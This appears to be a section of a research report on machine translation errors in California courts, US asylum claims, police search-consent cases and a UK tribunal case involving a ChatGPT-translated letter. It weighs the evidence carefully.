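The Punjabi translation omitted "not", which reversed the meaning, but the speaker's next answer corrected it. Spanish often leaves out the subject of a verb, so the app had to add one and supplied "you". The clerk still seems to have understood the visitor who was afraid, since the advice to contact law enforcement fits the intended meaning. The letter does not mention either follow-up, but both suggest that people can sometimes recover from a bad translation if the conversation continues.

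In the "Honda navi" conversation, the clerk and visitor did not resolve the misunderstanding. The clerk said "I don't understand", and when the visitor asked why, replied, "Because you don't make sense." The visitor asked why again, and the clerk said, "We're done." The exchange lasted 85 seconds. The advocates suspect that the app was set to the wrong language, in which case the visitor may have been speaking clearly.

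The "no contest" example casts doubt on the rule that the app was safe for short conversations. The clerk's message was seven words long, and the app recorded it without any error that would explain the mistranslation. A no-contest plea means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and nothing in the Spanish conveyed that. Spanish was also the only language for which the courts could add their own legal terms.

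### How far the examples can be trusted

The advocates chose these examples to argue against the app, and nobody has published an error rate. They call the records "rife with similar examples" but do not say how many conversations they read or how many had no errors. Most of the dated examples come from the app's first seven months. The latest, "no contest", is from November 2023, so the examples are little evidence of how the app performed in its final two years.

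The human translations have limits too, because they seem to be based on the app's transcripts. Where a transcript was wrong, the translator had to work out what the visitor had probably said. The readings of *DIU hay* and *diguay* as "DUI" are convincing because the sounds match and the rest of each conversation fits, but the reading "final document" is less certain.

The Judicial Council is in a better position to measure errors. Its specialist reviewed every Spanish message, and the 2020 report had recommended saving conversations for this purpose. A random sample of those messages would show how often the app left out, added or changed something important, but the Council does not appear to have published such a count.

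There is also no record of what happened to people after they left the counter. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026) says such errors cause people to miss court dates and lose chances to reduce fines. Those harms are plausible, but the letter does not document anyone who suffered them. It shows that the app gave people wrong or confusing information and that, in one case, a clerk stopped helping.

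### What court staff thought of the app

Court staff were more positive about the app than one might expect from the logs. In an undated survey in the released records, 18 respondents gave its translations an average rating of 7.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. A respondent in San Luis Obispo called the app a great relief for bilingual staff, and one in Yolo said it let them help people they could not otherwise have talked to.

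These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. One of the two 10s came from an office in Kings County that had not yet used the app. The only 1 came from Placer County, where staff had not got it working properly. Others may have rated it highly because their conversations seemed to go well, a problem shared with the survey of British public service workers described earlier. A respondent in Lassen County gave it a 7 but wrote that it "completely butchers" some speech and that typing worked much better. Typing has its own problems, though, as *diguay* shows.

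Ten of the 18 respondents also used telephone interpreters, some because the interpreters were faster or more accurate. San Benito County reported using the app inside a courtroom in emergencies, although the Council had designed it for use outside courtrooms.

In the National Center for State Courts' later focus groups, staff from five courts all valued being able to use the app to help someone immediately when no bilingual colleague was available. They agreed that it worked well for short, simple exchanges and should not be used for complicated ones. But a clerk often cannot tell how complicated a question is until they have understood it, as with the visitor with the DUI, who seemed at first to want some paperwork.

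Some courts seem to have barely used the app. *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* (Sleap, 2026) reports that San Diego's civil office used it about once a month from 2022 until spring 2026, or roughly 50 times in all. Clerks there preferred a telephone translation service. They found that the app had difficulty with people who spoke quickly, and software updates sometimes delayed it. A court spokesperson also said it was unavailable in Mandarin, which is odd because staff in Alameda County listed Mandarin among the languages it translated best.

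The interpreter shortage that the app was meant to ease continues. California has nearly 6.4 million residents with limited English, according to the American Translators Association's *Judicial Council to Continue Efforts to Improve the Availability of Court Interpreters* (2025). The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) reports that 30 of the 31 courts recruiting interpreters had a vacancy for Spanish, the state's most common language after English.

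The same survey of courts found fewer than ten complaints about language services statewide in the 2024–25 financial year, and complaints about the availability of interpreters had fallen. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of the app's accuracy, because someone who receives a fluent, wrong answer has no reason to complain, and someone who cannot talk to the clerk may not know how to.

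### The advocates' letters and the cancelled rollout

The advocates say courts stopped using the app in April 2026. In August, 35 organisations asked the Judicial Council to suspend all automated translation, according to the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026). They made their case in California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access Advocates' Comments* (2026), dated 4 August, and in the longer letter of 19 August. They feared that the courts would sign new contracts for similar tools before anyone had investigated the app.

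They mainly asked for a thorough review of how well the courts' 2015 language access plan had worked. On machine translation, they recommended that a qualified person review and approve every translation before a member of the public sees it. They also argued that the safeguards California's courts already apply to generative AI should cover translation. Prior review is practical for a notice or a form, but a live conversation would require a qualified translator to be present for every message, and that person could simply interpret. The recommendation would therefore in effect end machine translation for conversations at counters.

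In October 2026, the Judicial Council cancelled its plan for AI translation at counters statewide. It said the service first needed a review of its accuracy and efficiency, Sleap reports. If the review checks a random sample of conversations against the original audio, it could provide the error rate that has been missing since 2021. A review of transcripts alone would miss errors like the one that produced "IUD".

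Cancelling the rollout does not guarantee people an interpreter. California Rural Legal Assistance and the other signatories describe a self-help office in Yuba County that gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence the English forms for a restraining order and told her to complete them with Google Translate. That is riskier than the counter app in at least one respect, because she was not talking to a clerk who could ask a follow-up question. Merced County's self-help staff tell people to bring a friend or relative if no Spanish speaker is available.

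Telephone interpreting is the obvious replacement, because several courts already use it and their staff often prefer it. The advocates say staff across the state routinely fail to use it when people with limited English phone the court. They also say self-help staff at the Pasadena courthouse send people away when no bilingual colleague is there, instead of calling an interpreter. Better use of the telephone service might have prevented some of the conversations in the logs without any new technology.

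### Orange County's document translation system

Orange County's Superior Court was more cautious with written documents. It built its own system, the Court Application for Translation (CAT), and has certified translators check the output. A translator can compare the translation with the original before anyone relies on it, which a clerk at a counter cannot do.

CAT runs on Microsoft Azure, and the court trained it on its own terminology, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese (Thomson Reuters' *Navigating language translation*). The first phase covered low-risk texts, mainly educational material. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* describes what appears to be the same trial. Most of the first documents were short, but the court chose to include a 300-page handbook. The system had some difficulty keeping the handbook's structure and wording consistent.

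The second phase covers juvenile reports, which are long, sensitive and slow to translate by hand. The third includes translation from Spanish or Vietnamese into English. This order lets the court find problems in harmless texts before it tries documents that could affect a child's case. CA Court Translator, by contrast, was handling restraining orders within three months of its launch.

Human review does not guarantee an accurate translation, as the quickly corrected Somali drafts in the Boston hospital study showed. To find out whether its reviewers catch omissions, a court would need to recheck a sample of reviewed translations against the originals. Neither account of CAT gives an error rate before or after review.

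*Machine translation for language access in government settings*, published by S.A. Rodríguez and M.A. Jiménez-Crespo in July 2026, compares LLM, NMT and human translations of vital documents. Vital documents, such as notices of rights or hearings, are those that could have serious consequences if they were late or inaccurate. The advocates cite the study in support of human review, but their letter gives none of its results.

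The study is also more relevant to a system like CAT than to the counter app. It deals with written documents, while the "IUD" and "Sting the judge" errors both began in speech recognition. A better translation engine would have translated the same wrong words, unless it could detect from the conversation that they made no sense.

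## Machine translation in United States asylum claims

A bad translation in an asylum claim can be harder to recover from than one at a court counter, where people can sometimes ask again. The translation goes into a file, and a judge may compare it with the applicant's testimony months or years later.

The United States grants asylum to people who cannot safely return home because of persecution over their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Many applicants have little evidence apart from their own account, so the decision often depends on whether the judge believes them.

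### Where translation enters a claim

Asylum applicants tell their story several times. Those who ask for protection at the border usually describe it first to an officer through an interpreter. They then need a written application in English and translations of supporting documents such as police reports, news clippings and witness letters. If the case goes to court, they tell it again to an immigration judge.

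The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the immigration courts, pays for a human interpreter at hearings whenever a person cannot take part fully in English, according to *Immigration Courts* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 5.7 million of the nearly 6 million hearings of all kinds held in fiscal years 2022 to 2025 were for people who did not speak English. Together, these people spoke almost 600 languages.

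Applicants generally have to find their own help with the written application, which may be a lawyer, a volunteer or an app. A judge may therefore compare a machine translation of the written application with a human interpreter's version of the spoken testimony, and can mistake a difference between the translations for a change in the story.

The REAL ID Act of 2005 allows judges to base credibility findings on inconsistencies that are not central to the asylum claim. If a translation tool omits a beating from the written application, the applicant's description of it at the hearing may look like a later invention.

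The judge may not know that a translation was done by machine. EOIR neither bans generative AI in its proceedings nor requires anyone to disclose its use (Kocher, *AI Comes to Immigration Court*). In a June 2023 memo, EOIR warned judges that tools such as Google Translate were not accurate enough for official documents or sworn statements, and told them not to advise people to use such tools for court filings (quoted in Browning, *The Automation of Deportation?*, 2025). EOIR withdrew the memo in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025). It objected in part to the memo's direction that judges gather evidence outside court, but the withdrawal also removed the warning about Google Translate.

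### The "I" that became "we"

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) first reported the best-known case. In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, a network that works with migrants and asylum seekers, was helping a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan. A US judge had rejected the woman's asylum claim because her written statement did not match her first interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but the statement seemed to place other people there with her. Mirkhail went through the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

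By this report's definitions, this is a mistranslation, although it adds people to the scene. Quality checks can easily miss it. The guidelines for the 2021 critical error task, described earlier, listed a similar added "we" as harmless.

One possible cause is that the tool mistook Pashto for Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. The written word ما means "I" in Pashto sentences such as "I saw them", but "we" in Dari. No one has confirmed this explanation, and it would not account for every "I" in a statement, since Pashto uses a different word for "I" in other sentences.

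The story rests on Mirkhail's word. She could compare the languages and had seen the documents, so she is a better witness than someone repeating a rumour. But the report does not name the tool, the court or the judge, give a case number, or quote the statement or the ruling. An outsider cannot check whether the judge had other reasons for refusing the claim, or whether anyone pointed out the translation error before the ruling.

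It is also unclear who used the tool. The document was the woman's affidavit, which an applicant or her helpers would normally prepare, but Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* presents the case as a result of the government's reliance on machine translation. If a volunteer or a lawyer translated the affidavit with an app, restricting the government's use of such tools would not have prevented the error.

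Later versions of the story differ from the first. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator described a "recent" Dari translation that changed "I" to "we", and said a judge had rejected the case. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, from the same year, mentions at least one Afghan refugee whose claim had failed "in the past year", which does not fit a date of 2020. The details of a single case probably changed in the retelling, though there may have been two cases.

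Two retellings of the story add no new evidence. Browning repeats the Dari version in a law review, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, mentions an Afghan woman's case without giving a source.

Most of them also leave out how the case ended. Respond Crisis Translation lists it among those its translators later helped to win. If so, the error led to a refusal and a period of uncertainty, which are serious harms, but the woman eventually received asylum.

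### Other reported cases

A Brazilian man who uses the pseudonym Carlos told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that he had fled gang activity and spent six months in immigration detention in California. He speaks Portuguese and cannot read. He used a tablet's voice recorder and a machine translation app to fill in his asylum papers.

Browning, drawing on The Guardian's 2023 report, adds that staff at the detention centre spoke only English and Spanish and that the tool could not handle the asylum seeker's regional dialect. It translated the name of his home city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon". Part of his answer to the form's question about what he had suffered read "THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON". The tool had left the gang's name in Portuguese, including the ordinary word for "gang".

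According to the same answer, he was slapped "IN THE POLICE". This could mean that police officers hit him or that someone else hit him at a police station. The difference could matter a great deal because an asylum claim may depend on whether the state took part in the violence or failed to stop it.

Unlike the mistaken "we", much of this was visibly broken English. A judge could notice it and ask for a new translation, but the form still went to the court. Samara Zuza, the Respond translator who worked with Carlos, thinks his first attempts to get out of detention were rejected because of the errors. He left detention in May 2020, after they began working together. Courts were also ordering the release of some immigration detainees that spring because of the pandemic, so better papers may not have been the only reason. When he spoke to Context in 2023, he was living in Massachusetts and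 applying for US residency.

In another of Respond's cases, a woman who had fled domestic violence described abuse by *mi jefe*. The phrase means "my boss", but some Spanish speakers use it for their father. The tool translated it literally, and the authorities at first refused her claim. A human translator who did not know the slang might have made the same mistake, but could have asked why a boss appeared in an account of abuse at home. Respond says she too eventually won.

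Ariel Koren, Respond's founder, told Context about a fourth case, in which lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse. The app kept breaking down, and the lawyers ran out of time. This is the only reported case that clearly involves missing content, but the translation itself may have been accurate. Koren did not say what the detail was or how the case ended.

Translators also describe kinds of error without linking them to particular claims. Koren mentioned wrong time frames and names translated as months. Asad, for example, is both a man's name and a summer month in the Afghan calendar, so it could easily be mistranslated this way. Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond's Afghan team, found that tools he tested could not translate some Dari words for relatives or some military ranks. A former soldier who fought alongside US forces may need his exact rank to show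 why the Taliban would look for him.

Nearly all of these reports come from one organisation, which provides human translation and campaigns against replacing it with machines. Its staff see the errors directly, but they have little reason to publicise cases where a tool worked. Most of the reported errors are mistranslations, but omissions may be underreported. An error that contradicts another document can lead someone to look for its cause, while a missing sentence may only make the claim look weak.

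### The 40% figure

Two versions of a 40% figure appear in discussions of Afghan claims, and they do not mean the same thing.

In the Rest of World report, Yaseen said that if people relied on machines, he would expect "at least 40%" of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be incorrect. Respond's own statement quotes him without the words that marked this as his feeling and expectation, so it reads more like a finding.

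In the Context report, Koren said a translator in the group had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The report does not name the translator, who may have been Yaseen. Browning repeats this version of the estimate, which is about past cases rather than future decisions, and about problems of any kind rather than wrong outcomes.

Neither version gives the number of cases or says what counted as a problem. Even an exact count of one translator's cases could be far from the general rate, because people are more likely to look for a human translator when something has gone wrong. Suppose machine translation causes trouble in 50 of 1,000 claims. If 40 of those applicants go to a group of volunteer translators, along with 60 applicants who have had no such trouble, the volunteers will see problems in 40% of their cases. The true rate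 is 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

The 40% figure is therefore a reason to examine a random sample of claims, which no one appears to have done. It does not measure the error rate or the rate of wrong refusals.

### Which agencies use translation tools

Three agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deal with asylum seekers before they reach an immigration court. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) meets them at the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and detains people, and Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs the asylum offices.

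DHS publishes an inventory of its AI systems. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* analyses the December 2024 edition, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) covers the July 2026 update. The Common Dreams opinion piece *ICE’s New Immigration Detention Center Guidelines Make Them Even More Dangerous* quotes the rules for detention centres.

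| Agency | Tool and use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| CBP | CBP One, an app for people seeking asylum at the border; worked in three languages and closed in January 2025 | Just Security |
| CBP | CBP Translate, the agency's own translation app | Browning |
| ICE | Real-time translation, used in immigration interviews since June 2025 | FedScoop |
| ICE | Translation of emails and the contents of phones | Just Security |
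| ICE detention centres | Machine translation or generative AI, allowed for "non-critical communication" | Common Dreams |
| USCIS | Google Translate, for checking applicants' social media (reported in 2019) | Rest of World |

The table probably leaves out some uses. LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge hold contracts with federal immigration agencies and offer both human and machine translation. Each agency decides whether to use the machine service, so a contract alone does not show whether a person or a machine translated a document.

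ICE's real-time tool, developed with Microsoft Azure, matters most for asylum because of its use in interviews. In the December 2024 inventory, when the tool was still in development, DHS said that it did not affect people's rights, partly because staff would not use it alone for material vital to someone's rights or benefits. Just Security objected that officers would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines anyway.

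By July 2026, DHS had classified the tool as high-impact, a category that requires testing before deployment, staff training and monitoring for harm. The update also showed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, praised the entry for including the vendor, risks and safeguards, but criticised the delay.

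If an ICE officer records something a person did not say, that record could later be used to challenge their testimony, even though an ICE interview does not usually decide an asylum claim. A person who was never shown the English text would have no chance to correct it.

ICE has been less clear about what its officers use during arrests. In August 2025, it dropped Spanish lessons for recruits. DHS said technology would help officers communicate instead, but The Intercept (2025) could not get the department to name the technology. Three months later, two DHS officials said ICE had still not bought the new equipment, according to NBC News' *ICE has not yet purchased translation technology promised for new agents* (2025). If the inventory's date is right, the Azure tool was already running by then, so the officials were presumably talking about a different product.

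The detention rules allow staff to use AI to read and answer a detainee's complaint in another language if it concerns "basic issues". But staff, like the court clerks in California, cannot tell whether a complaint is basic until they understand it. If the tool omits a sentence about chest pain or an assault by a guard, the rest of the complaint may look routine.

No US immigration agency appears to have published an accuracy figure for any of these tools in Pashto, Dari or Haitian Creole. In 2023, a Google spokesperson told Context that all 133 languages in Google Translate met "a high standard for translation quality", without giving scores. A score for Persian would not be enough to establish how accurately the tool translates for Afghans. Leila Lorenzo, Respond's policy director, said on PBS News Hour that Google Translate treated Dari as part of Persian, although the language differs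 between Iran and Afghanistan.

Lorenzo also said that CBP One's Haitian Creole text contained mistranslations because CBP had relied on machine translation alone, but gave no examples. The medical studies described earlier tested machine translation for Haitian Creole and found mixed results, but its performance on hospital leaflets is a poor guide to its performance on a frightened person's account of violence.

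Azure also supplied the NMT system that did badly with Somali in the Seattle hospital study. ICE may be using a newer or different product, but the result shows why the department should publish accuracy for each language instead of one overall score.

### Britain, Canada and the rest of Europe

Evidence from other countries is mostly about related tools. Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has used an LLM since April 2026 to summarise asylum interview transcripts. Of 203 summaries it checked, 45 failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). Claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary the decision-maker reads. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

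Unlike a translation, a summary is supposed to leave things out. But when an interview has already passed through an interpreter, summarising it adds another step at which a detail such as "by the police" can be lost. Machine-translated evidence has also reached British judges, including a witness letter translated with ChatGPT, which Lee (2026) discusses in *AA v SOSHD*.

Some authorities also use software to help determine applicants' nationality. In *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence*, Vallorani (2026) describes systems that do this by comparing an applicant's accent with a database of voices. These systems do not translate what the applicant says, so their errors are not evidence about the accuracy of machine translation.

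In Canada, using a translation app has counted against people even when no translation error was reported. Browning describes two immigration cases, neither about asylum, in which couples had used an app to communicate. In one, the decision-maker took this as a sign that the couple could not really talk to each other and that the marriage was a sham. In the other, the decision-maker saw it as a sign that the applicant had made too little effort to learn English.

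### Applicants who have no other help

One argument for these tools is that many people get no language help at all. Carlos said he could not communicate with immigration officials, or even other detainees, for months. DHS's civil rights office received 208 allegations about language access over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study* (2024). As in the California courts, the number of complaints probably understates the problem.

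ICE does pay for human language help. In fiscal year 2024, its enforcement and removal branch spent $4.5 million on professional language services and had contracts covering 135 languages (ICE (2025)). Requests for written translation and audio transcription rose by 57% in a year. But the contracts help only if staff use them, and the immigration courts dealt with more than four times as many languages as the contracts covered.

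Backlogs add to the pressure. About 1.6 million asylum applications were waiting in December 2022, PBS News Hour reported. Human interpreting also slows the courts. In a courtroom, an interpreter can speak into the applicant's headphones while others are talking. The video system for remote hearings does not allow this, so everyone has to stop after each statement. Officials told GAO that this can double or triple the length of a hearing. Machine translation might save time in remote hearings, but any mistake would go directly into the testimony the judge uses to decide the case.

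Human translators are hard to find for some of the languages most in demand. Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteers, had four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as in 2021. Lawyers are also scarce for speakers of some languages. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Mandarin-speaking asylum seekers had a lawyer 79% of the time, compared with 39% for speakers of Kekchi, a Mayan language. The people most likely to need a translation app often speak languages that apps translate badly, and many have no lawyer who might notice the errors.

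Groups that help migrants disagree about whether to use machine translation. The Refugee Translation Project in New York refuses to use it at all. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *AI Translations in Community Advocacy*, written for community organisations that have lost federal funding, allows AI drafts if a person fluent in the language reviews them. But it advises against putting sensitive personal information into these tools, which would rule out most asylum statements. A Texas newspaper editorial, MyRGV's *Technology could help meet need to provide interpreters for immigration, other courts*, recommends that officials test translation apps and use the adequate ones when no interpreter is available.

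An asylum applicant who has no translator can be worse off refusing to use a translation app than using one. US law generally requires people to apply for asylum within a year of arriving, and a late application can fail even if the claim is strong. An applicant who files a badly translated form on time can still correct it, provided someone finds the errors before the hearing.

Back-translation can help applicants find some of those errors themselves, if the app reads the result aloud. The Afghan woman would probably have noticed "we". But it would not have helped the other two applicants. "My boss" translates back into Spanish as *mi jefe*, and "beautiful horizon" translates back into Portuguese as *belo horizonte*, so both would have heard exactly what they had said.

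## Court rulings on consent and evidence that passed through a translation tool

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a state trooper in Kansas used Google Translate to ask a driver if he could search a car, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Back-translation helped the driver challenge the search. In June 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that prosecutors could not use the drugs as evidence because they had not proved that the driver agreed to the search.

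Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police generally need a warrant to search someone's property. They can search without one if the person consents, but the government then has to prove that the consent was genuine. If the officer asked through a translation tool, the proof depends partly on the tool's translation.

### What the Kansas driver read

Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora at about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017 because the car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into a laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish translation on the screen and answered aloud.

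Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. By his account, Cruz-Zamora said "yeah, yeah go" and told Wolting not to steal his money.

In a later check, Google Translate turned the first version into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* normally means to look for something, so a Spanish speaker could take this as an offer to go and find the car. Google Translate translated it back into English as "Can I find the car". The usual Spanish verb for a police search is *registrar*. A program that checks only for missing or unsupported words would not flag this mistranslation, because every English word has a counterpart in the Spanish.

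Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording of the stop, said a Spanish speaker would not ask to search inside a car in that way. Sara Gardner, who had reviewed the recording, counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he seemed to read back a question about his driving licence as "Do you have a driver for the license?"

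Gardner also testified that Google Translate only translates literally and cannot take context into account. That is too strong, since an NMT system takes the whole sentence into account. However, a five-word question typed on its own provides very little context.

Wolting's camera recorded the sound of typing, but nobody saved what he typed or what appeared on the screen. Just before the supposed consent, Cruz-Zamora said something in Spanish about the front of the car and going to look for it, then asked *¿Cómo?* ("How?" or "What?"). Wolting asked if he understood, and Cruz-Zamora said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes."

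No one can be sure what question the driver was answering, because the Spanish sentence at the centre of the case is a reconstruction. It depends on Wolting's memory of the English, and on the assumption that Google Translate gave the same result during the stop as it did later.

### Why the judge excluded the drugs

The government had to prove that consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and that the police had applied no open or implied pressure. Judge Carlos Murguia considered all the circumstances and found that it had not. He accepted that Cruz-Zamora had understood some of the questions, but thought it impossible to know whether he was agreeing to a search or responding to what he took to be an order. Murguia also did not accept that Cruz-Zamora had consented by standing quietly at the roadside during the search.

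The remark about the money was probably the government's best evidence, because it suggests that Cruz-Zamora expected Wolting to search the car. But a person can expect a search without agreeing to it. Murguia included the remark in his account of the facts but did not discuss it in his reasoning.

Prosecutors also argued that the drugs should be admitted even if the consent was invalid, because Wolting had reasonably relied on Google's translation. US courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer acted in good faith, usually when someone else made the mistake. The prosecutors pointed out that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either. But an interpreter can notice confusion, rephrase the question and later testify about what each person said.

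Murguia thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options existed. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, but said he had not known one was available.

### Why other courts accepted the consent

American courts disagree on whether an officer can obtain consent through a translation tool. The table compares five cases, all from traffic stops of Spanish-speaking drivers.

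| Case | What the driver did | Did the court accept the consent? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna (Texas, 2017) | Opened the trunk after a request in English with gestures | It accepted that the officer had relied on the tool in good faith | Yes |
| Cruz-Zamora (Kansas, 2018) | Said nine times that he did not understand, then "yeah, go" | No | No |
| Ramirez-Mendoza (Pennsylvania, 2021) | Said it was "fine" | No | Yes, for another reason |
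| Carmenates (Pennsylvania, 2021) | Gave long answers, some of which the app did not translate | No | No |
| Ceja-Torres (Kentucky, 2025) | Nodded and showed no confusion | Yes | Yes |

Prosecutors in the Kansas case relied on *Salas Antuna*, an earlier Texas ruling. The Texas trooper had also used Google Translate, and asked *¿Puedo buscar?* while pointing to his eyes and the vehicle. The court acknowledged that the Spanish was imprecise, but the driver had already opened the trunk when asked in English, which suggested that the driver understood. Murguia distinguished the case because Cruz-Zamora had done nothing comparable. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, calls the results of the two cases mixed, and notes that police cannot expect an interpreter whenever they need one.

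The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had also accepted consent given through the phone app iTranslate, as Tung explains in *Can Cops Use iTranslate to Get Consent to Search?* That case began with a stop in Illinois in 2013.

The clearest contrary ruling since *Cruz-Zamora* is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025). A Kentucky trooper typed questions into Google Translate and showed the Spanish to Ceja-Torres, who answered in English. Ceja-Torres shook his head when the trooper asked if there was anything illegal in the car, and nodded when the trooper asked to search it. The trooper testified that he had used direct wording, that Ceja-Torres had answered appropriately throughout, and that other Spanish speakers had looked obviously confused when a translation failed.

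Neither the Kansas nor the Kentucky opinion quotes any Spanish text saved from the stop. This counted against the prosecutors in Kansas, who had to prove consent, but against the driver in Kentucky. The Kentucky trial court had already believed the trooper, and the appeal judges could overturn its factual findings only if they were clearly wrong. Their ruling therefore does not establish that the translation was accurate, and it carries less weight as a precedent because it is unpublished.

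The appeal judges relied heavily on the driver's lack of confusion, but a fluent mistranslation may not confuse the reader. If the trooper's question had been mistranslated as a request to see the car's papers, Ceja-Torres might have nodded just as readily. The translation may well have been correct. His nod is better evidence than his lack of confusion because he had shaken his head at the previous question, so he was not simply agreeing to everything.

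### A correct word that two courts doubted

Ceja-Torres's lawyers submitted screenshots in which Google Translate translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register". The appeal judges called this a hypothetical concern, and reasoned that a driver would have looked puzzled if an officer had asked to register his vehicle. But the word was presumably *registrar*, which means both "to register" and "to search", so the translation that the lawyers presented as an error may have been correct.

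The verb *registrar* was also at issue in *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*, a federal case quoted at length in *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*. Google Translate had used the verb, but the judge would not assume that it meant "to search" because the prosecutors gave no evidence that it did. A Spanish dictionary would have settled the point. Other courts had accepted *buscar*, which is less precise than *registrar* for searching a car.

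The judge had other reasons for rejecting the consent. According to the transcript of the stop, Google Translate turned the officer's question into a statement that he would like to search the car. A driver may feel less able to refuse a police officer's statement than a question. According to the legal news site Above the Law, the driver testified that she said "fine" because the officer had not made clear that he wanted to look inside the car or go through her belongings. He had not pointed at the car or asked whether she understood, even though the app had already produced bizarre translations.

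Prosecutors argued that Google Translate generally worked well. The judge replied that it "need only fail once" to invalidate consent, but still upheld the search because police had good reason to expect evidence of a crime in the driver's vehicle. In the US, this allows police to search a vehicle without a warrant or consent, according to Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication*.

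### Missing answers, and no tool at all

Most of these disputes are about mistranslation, but one involves omissions. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes *Commonwealth v. Carmenates*, in which a Pennsylvania trooper and a driver passed a phone back and forth to talk through Google Translate. The app left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about "a bear for the girl" and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them. In December 2021, a state appeal court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence.

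These omissions were easy to notice because the trooper had just heard the driver speak at length and then received nothing.

Refusing all language help can also make consent invalid. In *State v. Arce* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025), a Spanish-speaking driver repeatedly held out his phone so that the person on the line could translate, but the officer declined each time. The officer asked in English, "You're good if we look?", then told him that he was okay with her looking in the vehicle. He shrugged and said, "No problem." Later in the same stop, she got an interpreter to explain his rights because he could not follow them in English. The appeal judges found this inconsistent with the claim that he had understood the request to search, and they upheld the exclusion of the evidence. One of them called it a close case.

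### The ChatGPT letter in AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department

*AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British asylum case, involved a written translation that still contained part of a chatbot's reply. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against Home Office decisions, ruled on the case on 5 October 2026. Lee, a barrister, quotes the main passages of the judgment.

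A witness, YR, had written a letter supporting the appellant. In it, he said that the two had taken part in political activities together in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. When Judge C.J. Williams asked how the letter had been written, YR said that someone had helped him and that his daughter had translated it into English.

The judge then noticed that the letter's last sentence offered to turn the text into a formal affidavit, add language for a notary or make the wording more neutral, and ended "let me know and I can adjust it". Such offers are a common form of leftover chat text from LLMs, and this one gave the judge the impression that AI had drafted the letter.

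When the judge asked about ChatGPT, YR said he had written the letter himself in Arabic and used ChatGPT only to translate it. He said his daughter had then compared the two versions to check that the meaning matched. In his first answer, he had said that she translated the letter, but people may describe a check as a translation without meaning to mislead.

The daughter's check was sensible, but it had limits. The letter's final sentence was an offer to redraft it, and nothing YR wrote would have corresponded to that, so a careful comparison should have found it. She may have missed the sentence or thought it harmless, or YR may have copied the text again after she had finished. Because the letter reached the tribunal with a whole sentence added, the check is weak evidence that nothing smaller had changed.

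The judge called it unfortunate that it was left to the tribunal, not the appellant's solicitors who had filed the letter, to spot the stray sentence. He also criticised the lack of a proper witness statement with a statement of truth, in which the witness confirms that the contents are true. The solicitors could have caught the stray sentence by reading the English to the end, but that would not have revealed an omission.

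No one argued that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it, so the ruling does not settle how much weight a tribunal should give to machine-translated evidence. The objection to YR's evidence was that it went further than the appellant's own account of his involvement. An added word could create such a mismatch, as when the LLM described earlier turned a sea view into a breathtaking one. YR also gave evidence in person, and there is no sign that ChatGPT added "distinguished" to his letter, though only the Arabic original could rule that out.

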